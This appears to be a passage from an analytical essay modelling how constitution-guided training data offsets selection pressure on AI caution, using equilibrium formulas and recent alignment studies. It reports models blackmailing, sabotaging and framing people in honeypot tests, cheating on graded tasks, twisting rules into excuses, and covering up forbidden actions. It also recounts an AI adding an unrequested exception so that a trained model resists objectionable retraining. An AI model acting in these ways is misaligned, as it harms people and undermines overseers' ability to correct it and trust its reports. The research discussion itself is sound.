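5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

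Because the student started from the pretrained model, this was distillation with an editor between teacher and student.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model estimated which one better fitted a principle. A preference model learned to score answers from these comparisons and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

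Crowdworkers found the model from the first stage less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels of harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both. Choosing between answers therefore reduced harm a good deal further than rewriting had. But the second stage also used almost a million extra prompts, so the comparison doesn't establish whether rewriting or choosing reduces harm more for the same effort.

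### Editing and choosing

At the level of outputs, rewriting is transmission because it turns a draft, the ancestor, into a revision with a different trait. Choosing the better of two answers is selection, as is filtering. At the level of models, rewriting and choosing both fall under the transmission term.

The earlier equation for filtering and learning needs one more bracket. If rᵢ is the average trait of teacher i's kept outputs after rewriting, then

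Δzᵢ = (kᵢ − zᵢ) + (rᵢ − kᵢ) + (zᵢ′ − rᵢ)

Teacher B's outputs were 40% cautious, and a filter raised this to 52%. Suppose an editor then rewrites half of the remaining incautious answers to be cautious, which brings the training set to 76%, and the students' outputs end up 70% cautious. In that case, filtering added 12 percentage points, rewriting added 24, and learning subtracted 6.

Rewriting is most useful where a behaviour is rare. If only 2% of a teacher's answers are cautious, choosing the better of two answers raises the share to about 4%. An editor that makes 80% of the incautious answers cautious raises the share to about 80%. Bai and colleagues used their first stage partly because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never writes.

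An edit can also change traits unintentionally. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, each round of revision raised the answers' harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores. This resembles the tidiness filter's effect on caution, except that the two traits don't have to be correlated in the original answers, since the editor may cut useful material along with the harmful.

Developers can also change the drafts. They put part of the constitution in the teacher's prompt while it answers, then remove that text before training the student. Whether this counts as transmission depends on which model is treated as the ancestor. If the ancestor is the model under its ordinary prompt, the effect of the instructions is part of Δz. If the ancestor is the model with the constitution in its prompt, it is already more cautious, so Δz is smaller.

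### Where selection and training balance

Let z be the average trait of a generation of models. Selection among teachers shifts it by s, and training then moves it a fraction m of the way to the target θ:

z′ = (1 − m)(z + s) + mθ

The trait stops changing when z′ = z. Writing z\* for that value and collecting terms gives

mz\* = mθ + (1 − m)s

z\* = θ + s(1 − m)/m

With θ = 0.9 and s = −0.05, the trait's average settles at 0.70 if m is 0.2 and at 0.85 if m is 0.5. In the first case, selection lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.65 in each generation, and training raises it by 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.05. The average therefore stays a fixed distance below the target however long the process runs, and that distance shrinks quickly as m grows.

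The teacher-student slope in this model is 1 − m, so an experiment like the one described for harm avoidance could estimate m if every student's training included the constitution-guided data. The estimate would reflect the combined pull of that data and the base model. Suppose the base model counts as 10 examples averaging 0.5, and the developers add 30 examples averaging 0.9. The effective target is then (5 + 27)/40 = 0.80. With m = 0.2 and the same selection as before, the trait would settle at 0.60.

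Frank describes many problems in biology as a balance of this sort, in which the selection term and the transmission term are equal and opposite. In the simplest case, mutation keeps producing a harmful gene and selection keeps removing it. If mutation creates the gene in 1 of 100,000 copies per generation, and each copy's chance of being passed on is 1% lower, the gene settles at a frequency of about 1 in 1,000. In biology, selection usually improves a trait and imperfect copying degrades it. Constitution-guided data is meant to improve traits through transmission instead.

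Frank also notes that the ratio between the two forces changes with the trait's average. With m = 0.2 and an average of 0.85, selection lowers the average by 0.05 per generation and training raises it by only 0.02. At an average of 0.50, selection still lowers it by 0.05, but training raises it by 0.09. Measurements from a single generation therefore can't establish that one force is stronger in general.

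Holding s constant is the least realistic assumption in the model, because selection depends on how much the teachers vary. If the models' caution scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance is 0.01, and an s of −0.05 requires fitness to fall by 5 per unit of caution. A teacher 0.10 more cautious than average would have only half the average influence, which is severe selection. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the same teacher would lose only an eighth of the average influence. When every developer trains towards the same target, their models become more alike, so selection has less variation to act on.

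### Using the data once, or not at all

The equilibrium lasts only if the pull acts in every generation. Suppose the average starts at 0.70, selection lowers it by 0.05 per generation, and students otherwise copy their teachers faithfully. If developers use constitution-guided data once, with m = 0.5, the next generation averages 0.775, and the three after it average 0.725, 0.675 and 0.625. Without the data, the four averages would have been 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Using the data once delays the decline by two and a half generations but doesn't stop it.

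Even that lead disappears if the base model has its own pull. With a pull of 0.2 per generation, the lead of 0.125 falls to 0.064 after three more generations, and the trait eventually reaches the level it would have reached anyway. A developer who returns to the same base model for each release, as DeepSeek did when it made Dev3 from V3-Base, would have to add the data again each time. Putting the data into the base model's own training instead changes the starting tendencies of every student later built on that model.

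Some developers may gain influence by leaving the data out. Suppose that models trained with it have a caution of 0.85 and models trained without it have 0.40. The second group starts with 10% of the influence but is 25% fitter. After ten generations, its share has grown to 51%, and average caution has fallen from 0.805 to 0.62. Neither group's caution has changed, because selection has acted on training recipes, which Dalla Riva treated as a separate unit. A developer who improves m in its own models does nothing to stop this selection. Average caution would fall less if the second group learned from the first group's outputs and picked up some of their caution.

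### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of current practice. It describes an effort to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goal. The tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

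They first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, then on a smaller set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answered under added instructions and filtered | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
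| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In both smaller honeypot sets, the filter had removed every answer that took the bait, so selection on the visible action could not improve the data further. If the answers before filtering were misaligned at Sonnet 4's test rate of 22%, the filter improved the data by 22 points in both cases. The students then fell 15 points short of the filtered examples in one case and 3 in the other, so the improvement between the two cases came from a smaller learning shift. The added instructions asked for openness, honesty and respect for rules, and the resulting answers more often explained why the bait was wrong, a trait the filter didn't score.

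Claude produced the advice data by writing and revising dilemmas, answering them under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewriting each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting of the answers, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas made no clear difference.

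This is strong evidence that editing answers can matter more than generating them under good instructions or discarding bad ones, but it doesn't establish a general ranking. Added instructions alone worked well for the honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues suggest that newer models could probably combine the last two steps. Sonnet 4 may have needed a second attempt to write answers that work well as training data.

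The model trained on advice data also had the best overall score in an automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct, while training on honeypots hadn't reduced misconduct in general. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on honeypots. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is the better evidence.

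### Changing the learner

Some constitution-guided data contains no examples to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution, and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on the stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written about blackmail. The researchers think the training changed the model's predictions of how an AI behaves, which it had learned partly from science fiction.

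*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by first training two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

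Both students saw the same examples, so neither filtering nor rewriting can explain the difference between them. The documents changed how each student generalised, which is part of the learning shift in the Price equation. In a more serious test, Li and colleagues combined documents about a specification with examples of good conduct. Misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced them nearly as much. With enough examples that included reasoning, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

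### Narrow and broad change

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

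The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to particular distant tests and others didn't. Some of their results also suggest narrow generalization. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, a gap that remained in Opus 4.5.

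If the data has a narrow effect, m varies between situations. Suppose m is 0.5 for situations like those in the data and 0.1 for all others, with θ = 0.9 and s = −0.05 throughout. Caution settles at 0.85 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. A developer who tests only the first group will conclude that the data almost completely offsets selection. Developers can avoid this mistake by also testing situations that nobody considered when writing the data. But once they start choosing data by the results of that test, it no longer shows how the model behaves in situations far from the data.

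### What survives later training

To check whether the gains last, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made the later training push the other way. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, using documents, filtered answers and a judge that rewarded obedience. They then rewarded it for breaking a rule. In one experiment, the model earned rewards for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The table gives the share of new disguised requests that received a seriously harmful answer:

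| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | Similar to the constitution-trained models |
| Constitution-trained | 60% | About the same as the original |
| Constitution-trained, with obedience still rewarded on some other prompts | Lower than without that reward | 65% |

The constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Models taught without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay didn't come specifically from that rule. By the end, the rule still appeared in the constitution-trained models' reasoning but no longer controlled their answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

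In the other experiment, the models could earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. When Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a test, the models cheated just as much. In terms of the equilibrium, the questions continued to bias the models toward the constitution in conversation but hardly did so in programming.

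Other traits lasted better. On simple written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. After training on the disguised requests, the original model lied more often, while the constitution-trained models' rate of lying hardly rose. So later selection may undo the designed bias only for the behaviour it rewards, which matters if commercial pressure acts on one or two traits. The evidence comes from only one 20-billion-parameter model and one run of constitution training for each version.

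The experiment also bears on whether giving reasons for rules matters. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models much less likely to twist those rules into excuses. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases with bare rules and 2% with explanations. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between bare and explained rules once reinforcement learning rewarded breaking them. The explanation in their experiment appealed to America's national interest, which may be a poor reason for avoiding harm. It's also possible that good reasons guide a model in new situations but don't protect it from a reward for breaking the rules.

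The earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review are similarly divided. Good behaviour mostly lasted when later training was neutral or supported it, but it sometimes faded during training for capabilities, and a small amount of conflicting data could erase it. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which had Claude devise ways to improve alignment, reports encouraging gains but doesn't test whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

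Training the base model may have more lasting effects than fine-tuning. Both *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that further fine-tuning easily undoes earlier fine-tuning and lets a model drift back towards what it learned in pretraining. In the linear learner, this drift is a return to θ. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to move θ itself by adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the resulting model was misaligned in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text. A model given extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up below 34%, so part of the benefit may come from training on more text about AI conduct of any kind.

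There is very little evidence about how distillation changes the effects of constitution-guided data. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a finding that distillation degrades safety, but that finding doesn't isolate the effect of training on a constitution. Tang and Yen's average slope of 0.74 for one student model suggests that a teacher made 0.20 more cautious by its constitution might make its student about 0.15 more cautious. But their teachers trained on 22 short scenarios, and a character built from millions of tokens may be passed on differently. A direct test would train two copies of a teacher, one with the constitution-guided data and one without, and compare students trained on each one's answers to ordinary questions.

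### The writer and the target

A model usually writes constitution-guided data, and it may pass on its own traits along with the constitution's. The risk from hidden traits is usually greatest when writer and student share a base model. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, gives an anecdote about a more visible trait. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help produce documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, though the same technique had worked for other beliefs. The exception may not have caused this, but anyone who read the documents could have found it.

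Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. This precaution helps only with traits that someone has measured. Using several unrelated writers would make their hidden traits less likely to add up, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all share. The constitution isn't independent of the models either, since Anthropic credits several Claude models with contributing to it.

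In the equilibrium formula, an error in θ shifts the result by the same amount. If the writer's habits lower the effective target from 0.9 to 0.8, the trait settles 0.10 lower whatever the value of m. Stronger training can overcome selection, but it can't correct a wrong target. If selection happens to push against the error, a larger m makes the result worse.

Bai and colleagues saw a mild case of selection for the wrong target. Models trained too long against their preference model became harsh with users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The ability to make such corrections is the main reply to the worry about wrong targets, because people can read and correct a constitution, but nobody can read tens of thousands of preference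 labels and see their combined effect. However, people can correct only the errors they notice, and Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc.

### How strong the opposing selection is

The value of −0.05 for s is an assumption, because nobody has measured how commercial choices among teachers change caution across the industry. Measuring this would require each teacher's share of the next generation's training data and caution scores for all the teachers on the same test. The published counts of exchanges between American and Chinese companies cover only a few of the links between teachers and students, and don't include caution scores.

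Even the sign of s is uncertain. Businesses may prefer careful models because mistakes are expensive, in which case selection would push in the same direction as the constitution. With s = +0.05 and m = 0.5, caution would settle at 0.95, above the target, and developers might have to worry about needless refusals instead.

The formula can still say how strong the training would have to be. To keep the trait at or above some level L when selection lowers it, m must be at least

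|s|/(|s| + θ − L)

For a target of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.8, this is one third if s is −0.05 and one half if s is −0.10. Developers could estimate their own m and calculate how much selection their data would offset. They should count only selection that affects how much later models learn from each model, because a careless model with most of the market would still have a cultural fitness of zero if no later model learned from its outputs.
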